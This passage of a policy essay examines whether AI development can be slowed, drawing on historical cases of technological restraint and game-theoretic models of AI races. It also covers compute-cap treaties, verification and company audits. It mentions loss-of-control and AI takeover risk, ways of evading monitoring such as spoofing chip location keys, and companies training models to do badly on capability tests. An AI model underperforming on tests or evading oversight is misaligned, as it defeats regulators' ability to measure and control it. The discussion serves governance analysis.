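Heninger traces how this happened in his nuclear case study for AI Impacts, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). Local protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s and formed organisations that campaigned elsewhere. They never won a national ban, but regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger cannot tell whether activists intended this or whether regulators had no reason to care if plants got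 built.

His estimate of the loss is easy to reconstruct. The United States uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours of electricity a year. If a fifth of that came from nuclear plants instead of coal, and nuclear power under better rules cost $20 less per megawatt-hour, the saving would be 0.8 billion × $20 = $16 billion a year. Cleaner air would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year. But if nuclear power replaced natural gas instead, it would save almost no money and prevent only about 2,000 deaths a year. By 2022 coal supplied only a fifth of American electricity, so the higher figures assume that nuclear power would replace all the remaining coal power.

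Other countries made different choices about nuclear power. France gets 70% of its electricity from reactors. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. Germany decided to phase out its reactors after the Fukushima meltdowns in 2011 and closed the last ones in 2023. A study that Heninger cites found that closing half of the German plants raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution.

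Countries can therefore turn down a valuable technology for decades while their neighbours use it. They could do this because they had coal and gas, as people who think technological development is inevitable point out, and because a French nuclear power station does not threaten Italy.

Building fewer reactors also meant less invention. With many technologies, the cost falls by a roughly constant fraction each time the total ever built doubles. If that fraction were 20%, three doublings would cut the cost to 51% of its original level, but an industry that stops building misses these reductions. Heninger observes in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that countries still building reactors use designs that date from before 1970.

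### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 26 March 1975, prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) report in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that 188 states are parties to it, and that there is no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent since it took effect. The United States had already renounced these weapons in 1969. Generals had doubts about a weapon that acts slowly and can spread to their own side, so they probably lost little by giving it up.

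The treaty has no verification provisions, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly continued its programme on a very large scale. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

A major power broke the agreement for well over a decade, and other countries could not prove it. The ban on developing the weapons failed even though the norm against using them held. This is a bad precedent for AI, because some of the feared dangers arise during development, before anyone decides to use the system.

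### Human cloning, edited embryos and mirror bacteria

Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and nobody is known to have cloned a child since. Grace finds this striking because most countries held back without explicitly agreeing to. She thinks genetic technologies would make countries more competitive, though any such advantage from cloning would take at least decades, as Barnett and colleagues argued.

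Heritable editing of human embryos (germline editing) has a clearer use, preventing inherited disease. Scientists treated it much as they had treated recombinant DNA, publishing a call for restraint and then holding a conference. This restraint failed at least once, in 2018, when the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. A Chinese court later sent him to prison, and very few people have openly tried to follow him. The lost benefits are hard to estimate, partly because many couples can avoid passing on a disease by having doctors screen their embryos.

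The most recent case is mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. Many of life's molecules occur in only one of two mirror-image forms. A mirror bacterium would be made of the reversed forms, and immune systems might fail to recognise it. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create one unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. Some of them had previously hoped to make mirror cells themselves. They wanted to keep research on mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs, so they were giving up little beyond scientific interest. They also thought that building such a bacterium was at least a decade away. The restraint is therefore almost untested, though it began before there was an industry that might oppose it.

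### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet, most likely by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Heninger's second case study in the series, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), estimates that it would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring global benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. A single large country would have a net gain of about $10 billion a year, a hundredth or less of the global benefit, and would also be held responsible for any change in rainfall elsewhere.

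Until 2006 scientists published only one or two papers a year on solar geoengineering, because most of them considered it taboo. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. Researchers made two serious attempts at outdoor experiments between 2010 and early 2023 but completed neither. The British project SPICE ended in 2012. Harvard's SCoPEx planned a test flight in Sweden in 2021 that would not have released any particles, but its advisory committee put the flight on hold.

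The loss depends on whether geoengineering would work as hoped. Heninger is confident that its risks are much smaller than those of unchecked warming, but he includes among them "unknown unknowns", which experiments might reveal. Opponents resist experiments partly because nobody has shown that the method is safe, which would itself require experiments. A few people have gone ahead on a tiny scale. The American start-up Make Sunsets released less than 10 grams of sulphur per balloon flight in Mexico, which banned such experiments in January 2023.

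### Whether protest caused restraint

Protesters campaigned against several of these technologies and sometimes got what they wanted, but that doesn't prove they caused it. Charlie Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, measured the effect of protest as the probability of the outcome with protests minus the probability without them. He gave a range for each case, in percentage points:

- 30 to 60 for the cancellation of SCoPEx, and 10 to 30 for SPICE
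- 30 to 50 for Europe's halt on approving genetically modified crops in the late 1990s
- 10 to 30 for Germany's nuclear phase-out
- 1 to 15 for Sweden's decision in the 1960s to give up its nuclear weapons programme

Harrison spent only two to four hours on each case, so his conclusions are educated guesses. He also says he has taken part in AI protests.

The effect of protest is hard to establish because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. In Germany the demonstrations coincided with the Fukushima disaster and an electoral threat from the Green party, which had itself grown out of the anti-nuclear movement. Even if we knew exactly how much protest raised the chance of a phase-out, we would need to know the starting chance to work out how likely it is that protest made the difference. Suppose protest raised the chance by 20 percentage points and never made a phase-out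 less likely. If the chance rose from 60% to 80% and a phase-out followed, the probability that protest made the difference is a quarter (20/80). If the chance rose from 10% to 30%, that probability is two-thirds (20/30).

The order of events gives a little evidence about whether opposition stopped these experiments. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people, wrote a letter opposing SCoPEx about a month before the committee suspended the flight, and Harrison reasonably thinks the letter was the main cause. Campaigners against SPICE published their open letter later on the same day that the organisers postponed the test, so it can't have caused the postponement, though fear of such opposition contributed to it. SPICE's lead scientist attributed the test's eventual cancellation to a conflict of interest over a patent.

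Companies sometimes have their own reasons to accept restrictions on a technology. Campaigners publicised the damage that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, do to the ozone layer. By the mid-1980s the CFC manufacturer DuPont had also realised that global rules would create a profitable market for its substitutes.

Genetically modified crops are better evidence for the power of protest. Public opinion in Europe turned against them between 1996 and 1999, even though they had caused no disaster and the industry lobbied hard. Europe now grows 0.05% of the world's genetically modified crops. Farmers elsewhere had access to the same crops and planted them widely, which gives a rough idea of what might have happened in Europe without the campaign. The comparison is imperfect because mad cow disease had shaken Europeans' trust in their food at about the same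 time.

Harrison also looked for cases where protest might have worked, so his sample can't show how often protest fails. France had large anti-nuclear protests too, but its government had launched the reactor programme without a parliamentary debate and built the plants anyway.

### Which cases resemble AI

The table compares the cases with frontier AI. The entries are rough judgements, and those for recombinant DNA describe the situation in 1974.

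| Technology | Commercial value | Military value | Able actors | Visibility of the work | Agreement on the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Promising but distant | Speculative | A small but growing number of laboratories | Fairly high, since one agency funded most of it | Disputed, but scientists agreed to wait |
| US nuclear power | High, with substitutes | Low for power plants | A few reactor builders | Very high | Public more worried than many experts |
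| Cloning and germline editing | Modest | Low | Many laboratories | Low until a birth | Broad |
| Biological weapons | None | Doubtful | Many states | Low | Very broad |
| Solar geoengineering | Low for any one company | Low | Large countries | High at full scale | Disputed, most climate scientists opposed |
| Mirror bacteria | Low | Low | Nobody yet | Moderate | Broad so far among specialists |
| Frontier AI | Very high | High | A handful of companies, mostly in two countries | Data centres visible, their use much less so | Disputed |

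The biggest weakness of the historical case is that none of the earlier technologies combined very high commercial value with high military value. Maas notes that states found it easier to abandon projects that had a long, uncertain path to any payoff and made no money along the way, or that belonged to a single institution. AI companies, however, make money from each new model. Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work for later disputes because economic interests and entrenched opposition had grown up around them, and AI has plenty of both.

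Nuclear power is the closest match to AI in commercial value and the size of its facilities. Harrison cites an estimate that a 2010 law extending the life of German reactors was worth about €73 billion in extra profits to energy companies. The government reversed the decision the following year, which shows that governments can overrule big companies with a lot to lose. But a reactor under construction is easy to recognise, while AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine.

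Biological weapons are the closest match to AI on secrecy between rival states, and that comparison favours the pessimists, but the small number of AI developers favours the optimists. If each able actor has a 1% chance per year of breaking a ban, independently of the others, the chance that nobody breaks it in ten years is about 61% with five actors (0.99^50) and less than 1% with fifty (0.99^500). Real actors influence each other, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why it matters that so few companies can build frontier models. Heninger adds that at several stages of the chip supply chain, only one or a few companies in the world can do the most advanced work.

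How well a restriction must work also depends on how much failure the world can tolerate. Two badly run nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a rule that stops most of them prevents most of the harm. He Jiankui's experiment was a serious breach of the ban on germline editing, but it affected three children. If a single uncontrolled AI system could endanger everybody, a ban that worked as well as that one would not be good enough.

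Heninger writes that most of the historical evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years. That figure partly reflects timing, since many of the relevant rules date from the 1970s and some are still in force. The longest pauses also involved technologies that had good substitutes or would have earned little for those who held back. The pause on recombinant DNA research, which scientists badly wanted to continue, lasted seven months. The year or two Amodei hopes for would be longer than that, in an industry with far more money at stake, but much shorter than the American freeze on new reactors.

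## Competition between companies and between states

AI's unusual mix of commercial and military value gives even people who fear it a reason to build it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example. Suppose the US government is about to develop superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. It also estimates a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence if the US holds back, and it considers being at China's mercy as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will build, because a 10% chance of ruin is better than a 20% chance.

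The same government would hold back if it put the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%. Its decision therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do, and vice versa. Companies can reason about each other in the same way.

### How fear changes the game

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, models the AI race as a game in which two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds, both get 0. If one side wins the race and controls its AI, it gains W and the other side loses W. The winner loses control with probability p, in which case each side loses D. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, so the possible gains and losses of W cancel out, leaving only the risk of losing D.

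This example uses invented values, W = 10 and D = 90. If p is 5%, the expected result for a side that builds alone is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. The table shows one side's expected result in each case, for a low and a higher chance of catastrophe.

| This side | The rival | Result if p = 5% | Result if p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 |
| Builds | Holds back | 5 | −10 |
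| Holds back | Builds | −14 | −26 |
| Builds | Builds | −4.5 | −18 |

At 5%, each side does better by building, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 rather than 0 if the rival doesn't build, and −4.5 rather than −14 if the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides build and get −4.5, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if neither built.

At 20%, a side whose rival holds back should hold back too, because 0 beats −10. But if the rival builds, building is better, because −18 beats −26. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. It has two stable outcomes (Nash equilibria), both sides holding back or both building, in which neither side gains by changing its choice alone.

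The switch happens where building alone stops being worthwhile, at (1 − p)W = pD, or p = W/(W + D). This threshold is 10/100, or 10%, in the example, and would be 1% if catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good. Hunter Ash, a critic of AI restraint, claimed that holding back makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%. That is roughly right only for someone who thinks catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

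A stag hunt still requires trust. Let q be the probability that the rival holds back. When p is 20%, holding back has an average payoff of −26(1 − q) and building has one of −10q − 18(1 − q). The two are equal at q = 4/9, so a side should hold back if it is more than 44% confident that its rival will too. In general, the trust needed is (1 − p)W/(pD). It falls to 11% if p is 50% and rises to 81% if p is 12%. If p is below 10%, the formula gives more than 100%, so no amount of trust is enough.

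These numbers describe decision-makers' beliefs, which may be odd. One commenter on the post pointed out that a leader who hopes superintelligence will save them from ageing and death might value winning enormously. The two sides may also disagree about the danger. If the United States thinks p is 20% and China thinks it is 5%, China will build whatever the United States does, and an American government that knows this will build too. Restraint works only if both governments are afraid and each knows that the other is.

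Trust is harder with more rivals. If one side needs 44% confidence that all of five rivals will hold back, and they decide independently, it needs about 85% confidence in each. AI companies face this problem, but a government can solve it for those in its own country by binding them all at once. Countries have no such authority above them. However, a company can lose no more than it owns, a limit that applies less to countries. If an accident would do far more damage than that, the company will count only part of the damage, which makes its situation closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

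### Slowing instead of stopping

Countries can also choose to go slower without stopping. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two countries choosing between normal and accelerated development. The country that reaches AGI first gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. If only one accelerates, the other still has a probability x, less than a half, of reaching AGI first.

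Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's expected winnings by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, the game is a stag hunt, and the trust a country needs is the gain divided by c. Suppose A − B is 60 and c is 24. If caution cuts the chance of winning to 10%, the gain is 24 and a country needs complete trust. If caution cuts it to 30%, the gain is 12 and the country needs 50% trust. A mild slowdown therefore requires less trust than a drastic one if it removes as much of the danger, but it may not.

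Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, so a country can punish cheating by accelerating in later rounds. This threat is effective if many rounds probably remain and if joint caution leaves both countries better off in the meantime than a joint race. It has almost no effect if AGI could arrive in the next round. Each country must also be able to notice when the other cheats. An agreement would therefore be easier to sustain if the countries made it early, when AGI still seemed some way off. Root (2026) built a different model at RAND and also concluded, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, that cumulative dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

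### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an earlier and more influential model, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

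A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, two things happen:

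- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ.
- In the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster is higher by ε, so the team loses ε/n.

The teams stop cutting safety when the gain from cutting further equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). If μ and e are both 1 and there are five teams (n = 5), s is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

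If every team knows every capability, the result depends on the leader's margin over the second team. The leader can afford a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses s = 0.3 if enmity is 1, and s = 0.6 if enmity is 0.5. The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
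|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the model, more enmity between teams always makes disaster more likely. More teams usually do too, except when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. For example, when the relative importance of skill (μ) is 5 and enmity (e) is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. Raising μ also reduces the danger, because precautions then lower a team's chance of winning by less.

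In this result, teams are surprisingly safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to skip precautions. In a stag hunt, teams instead need to know whether the rival is keeping its promise. Inspectors would probably reveal some of both kinds of information.

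Several of the model's assumptions are unrealistic. In the model, a team that goes slowly enough can make its AI completely safe, which nobody knows how to do in reality. The teams can't decline to build, they choose their safety level only once, and they all dislike each other equally. Their capability is a matter of luck, although real companies buy much of theirs by spending on chips and salaries. Precautions bring a team no commercial benefit, although real customers may prefer a reliable product. The percentages are therefore not forecasts. The effects of enmity and of a narrow lead are more believable, because they depend on little more than a trade-off between speed and safety.

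In the model, a disaster is also never worse than a rival's victory would be at full enmity. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this limit. Its two countries each either pause or race with a 15% risk of disaster, and the harm from a disaster, C, can be many times the value of a safe win. For evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that both race if C is below about 1.6 and both pause if it is above about 8.9. Between those values they play a stag hunt, in which each country is better off pausing only if the other also pauses.

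An uneven race can instead end with the leader pausing and the laggard racing. This happens if the leader would win 88% of the time when both sides made the same choice, and C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. American opponents of slowing down fear this outcome. But "pause" is misleading, since a country that pauses in this model can still win, and its AI is then perfectly safe.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried about AI, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite open letters, polls, summits and new safety institutes. A government gives up much less by founding an institute than by surrendering a lead in AI, so this is weak evidence about whether governments would agree to a moratorium. Two of the authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

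### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue against the case for an American race to superintelligence. Advocates of racing assume that the first state to develop superintelligence will gain a military advantage decisive enough to overcome even a nuclear-armed rival. They also assume that states are rational, want above all to survive, and understand what superintelligence would mean. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and derive three dangers from them.

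War is the most immediate risk. If superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, Chinese leaders would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack it before it was finished. They wouldn't attack if they didn't understand the stakes, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but huge data centres are hard to hide. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be very close and nobody would have time to spare for safety. Chinese spying wouldn't solve the problem either, because China would keep up if it could steal the research and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

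Another risk is loss of control, since a system that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's. An advantage can be decisive only if capability jumps faster than rivals can respond, and a jump that fast would also leave researchers very little time to work out how to control the system.

Even a superintelligence that obeyed its operators could destroy the democracy that the race was meant to defend. The few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their country, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive if the United States won the race.

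They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, their name for a stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (The printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, contradicting their text.) With these payoffs, a state does better on average by holding back if it is more than 1/9, or about 11%, confident that its rival will do the same. In their example of the fearful American government, the threshold was 90%. The confidence a state needs therefore depends heavily on the payoffs assumed, which nobody can measure.

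The best reply is that mutual restraint would be better but the two countries can't reach it. In a stag hunt, a country that expects its rival to build should build, and Katzke and Futerman agree that inspections don't change this. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, expects any agreement made when superintelligence is near to be extremely unstable because either side could easily break out of it. Ash adds that deterrence would not help, because a country that discovers its rival's finished superintelligence can't build its own in time, whereas a country under nuclear attack can fire back.

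Katzke and Futerman expect satellites, auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips to catch a cheat well before that point. They concede in a footnote that this would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with far less computing power. They also think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian AI are nearly indistinguishable and both will be everywhere. Their optimism about superintelligence depends on it being a separate project that inspectors can recognise. But the companies closest to it sell a new general-purpose model every few months, and one of those models may turn out to be the dangerous one.

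If progress is that gradual, the military advantage may never be decisive, which weakens much of the argument about war. But countries would still compete for ordinary economic and military reasons. The Manhattan Trap is therefore a good answer to Aschenbrenner, who thinks that a lag of a few months could become permanent, but a weaker one to an official who just wants the United States to have the better AI industry.

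### The American lead over China

How much the United States risks by slowing depends on how far ahead it is. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) puts the lead at about 4 to 8 months, somewhat less than Amodei's upper range of 6 to 12 months. Both estimates are informal.

Opponents of slowing AI development think it would give up America's lead over China. Weeks before he met Xi Jinping in September, President Trump asked American AI companies not to slow down, so that they would stay ahead of China, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. Roussel and colleagues report that it cited the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53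 billion of investment.

The counter-argument is that Chinese companies, like others behind the frontier, depend partly on the leading companies' models and methods, so an American slowdown would leave them less to copy or steal. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted.

A slowdown can last longer if China's progress depends partly on copying American work. Suppose the United States leads by six months, both countries now progress at the same pace, and China would need twelve months to close the gap without new American work to copy. China's own work then accounts for half its present pace. If the United States slows to two-thirds of its present pace, and the copied half of China's progress slows in proportion, China slows to five-sixths. The gap then closes by a sixth of a month each month, and the lead lasts 36 months. If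 China copied nothing, it would not slow down, and the lead would last 18 months. The slowdown delays American progress by 12 months in the first case and 6 in the second.

These figures are only as reliable as the estimate of a year, which comes from a group that wants AI development to slow down. Chinese researchers might also replace American ideas with their own more quickly than expected, and could keep learning from models that American companies had already released.

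American companies can't yet protect their models against a determined foreign government, so China might steal a superhuman model soon after an American company trained it. If the companies slowed down and spent the time on security, the United States could even have a bigger lead when it matters most. That assumes they would improve their security much faster than they have so far.

AI Futures Project also suggests that the United States could speed up again if China came close to dominating, but it would have to notice in time. The two sides would also be nearly level by then, which is when the leader in Armstrong's model takes the fewest precautions. Unless China slows too, the United States can use up its lead only once. AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain about a year at most if it slowed alone, while an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades.

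### The superintelligence dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that officials had discussed it during trade consultations. Xi visited Washington later that week, and the two countries agreed to hold regular exchanges on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the two sides would meet for the dialogue by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

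Even the name for AI caused some difficulty. Trump calls it "super intelligence" and wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry would say only that it respected the American wording. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports this, along with China's wish to give the United Nations a central role. In November, Bessent described the dialogue as established and said the two countries were setting up the incident channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026),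 an account of his remarks by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, does not mention whether the two sides had held the November session.

Neither country has promised to slow down, and Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. A government that sees no such threat is in a prisoner's dilemma, where assurances from the other side give it no reason to slow down. The incident channel might still be useful. If each government promptly told the other about events like the attack on Hugging Face, both would see the same evidence of danger and know that the other had seen it. But they could stay silent about their worst accidents, since admitting one would reveal to a rival how advanced their systems were.

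## Rules and technical limits that could slow AI development

Researchers and company heads have made detailed proposals for how the two countries, or one of them alone, could slow AI development. Each proposal limits something that outsiders could in principle measure, such as chips, the age of a model or a test score. The real aim is to limit danger, which nobody can measure well, and most ways of evading the rules exploit the difference between how dangerous a system is and what the rules measure.

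### A cap on training compute

The strictest detailed plan is a draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic calculations a chip performs). Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, while smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models. The halt would last until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

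The cap is low enough to prohibit training DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP) again from scratch. Scher and colleagues prefer a low cap because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and a cap that is too high could be disastrous.

The coalition would enforce the cap by tracking chips, because frontier training needs many of them and few companies can make them. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using supply-chain records, electricity consumption and tips from whistleblowers, and inspectors would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility.

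Sixteen chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations a second would together take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach the cap of 10^24. Someone who secretly linked 100 such clusters could in principle reach the cap in a week, though slow connections between the sites would make it take longer.

Developers can also improve AI with better algorithms, without more compute. The coalition would therefore ban some research on algorithms, as well as research that would make monitoring harder. It would rely largely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect banned research. This is probably the weakest part of the plan, because a small group of researchers is much harder to find than a data centre.

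Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and could create some opportunities for authoritarian power. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. They also think partial measures would achieve little. By their estimate, an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did.

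### What countries could verify

A treaty like this is worth little if either side can cheat unnoticed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check each other's compliance, assuming that a well-funded government is trying to deceive the inspectors.

The easiest task is locating the chips. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Servers around the world could also check a chip's location by sending it signals and timing its replies. A chip that replies within two milliseconds can be no more than 300 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. But each chip would need a secret key to identify itself, and a government that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Current chips are probably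 not secure enough to prevent this.

It is harder to verify that a known data centre isn't carrying out a large training run. The operator could log every job, and inspectors could repeat a random sample to see whether the results matched. If 1% of the logged jobs were false, repeating 300 would give inspectors about a 95% chance of exposing at least one false job. But the jobs contain commercial and military secrets, so the inspectors would have to repeat them in a data centre that both countries trusted, and no such data centre exists.

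Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about restricting the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to its weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, one full set of updates is about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, whereas a user's question and the answer are a few kilobytes. Inspectors could let 128 chips exchange data freely with each other but give the group only a very slow connection to the outside. The chips could still serve customers, but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. The restriction needs only small changes to existing technology. However, developers are learning to train models across distant sites with less communication, which would make it less effective.

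Another option is a tamper-proof processor attached to each chip, which would record the chip's work and could control which other chips it connects to. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Countries might also want to test each other's models, but they would need to be sure the model they tested was the one in use. The tests are also still crude.

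Scher and Thiergart judge that countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement even if they needed to do so very soon, though they also say that most of the methods they examined need years of research. Early verification could still work because physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors who can walk through a building, for example, have less need for chips that report their own location. The optimistic conclusion therefore depends on leaders being strongly committed to an agreement and letting foreign inspectors into their most sensitive facilities. That is a big assumption, because the two governments have only just agreed to set up a channel for reporting accidents.

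### Controlling how companies use their chips

Within one country, a government can order companies to let auditors in. AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals use auditors with roughly the access of an employee. The simplest proposal is a temporary pause, in which companies would have to use all their chips to serve outside customers. The pause would need almost no preparation, but AI Futures Project intends it only as a stopgap. Companies could generate training data before it began, and their staff could keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

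A more lasting rule would reserve shares of each company's compute for specific uses. For example, a company would have to use at least 70% to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% to develop more capable models. It would keep earning money while its work on more capable models slowed. A company could cheat by having a customer generate training data and send it back, so AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

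Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, since many projects do both. AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the results and nearly all the code from their safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would then pay for work that benefits its competitors. But companies might keep their best models and methods out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. AI Futures Project would therefore start with a share of about 5% and raise it only if the arrangement worked.

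A fixed share also becomes less restrictive as companies acquire more chips. AI Futures Project assumes that safety research would contribute as much to capabilities as another 5% of compute. A company that now uses half its chips to develop better models would therefore effectively have 10% under the rule, a fifth of what it had before. If it doubled its total number of chips every year, it would be back at the old amount in about 2.3 years. AI Futures Project also points out that a constant share gains most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak, although time would be more valuable later. It suggests measuring capabilities and adjusting the shares accordingly. Companies might then train their models to do badly on the tests, but auditors could look for signs of that.

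Another rule would allow companies to use a model in AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This would directly interrupt recursive self-improvement, and models would probably reach the public before they helped to build their successors. The rule would slow progress most if AI were greatly speeding up research, so people who doubt that this will happen should have little reason to object. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, which is difficult when the same model also writes a company's ordinary software.

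AI Futures Project would most like to limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that each company's work leads to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1% per month. A company could then choose the cheapest way to reduce the risk, such as using a less efficient but safer design, instead of just slowing down.

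The 1% monthly ceiling is alarming, given that American aviation regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The AI Futures Project derives its figure from an example in which racing at full speed brings a 75% chance of an AI takeover, and careful regulation could cut this to about 40% while the United States kept its lead over China. If three companies each ran an independent risk of 1% a month for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42%. If the slowdown extended that period to 30 months at the same monthly risk, the total would be about 60%. A longer slowdown therefore needs a lower monthly ceiling to keep the total risk the same.

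The assessors' estimates would also be largely guesswork. Companies would press the assessors for low numbers, and a government could use high numbers to punish a company it disliked. AI Futures Project recognises both problems. Shares of compute are a worse measure of danger, but they leave less room for favouritism.

### Amodei's legislation and the waiting period

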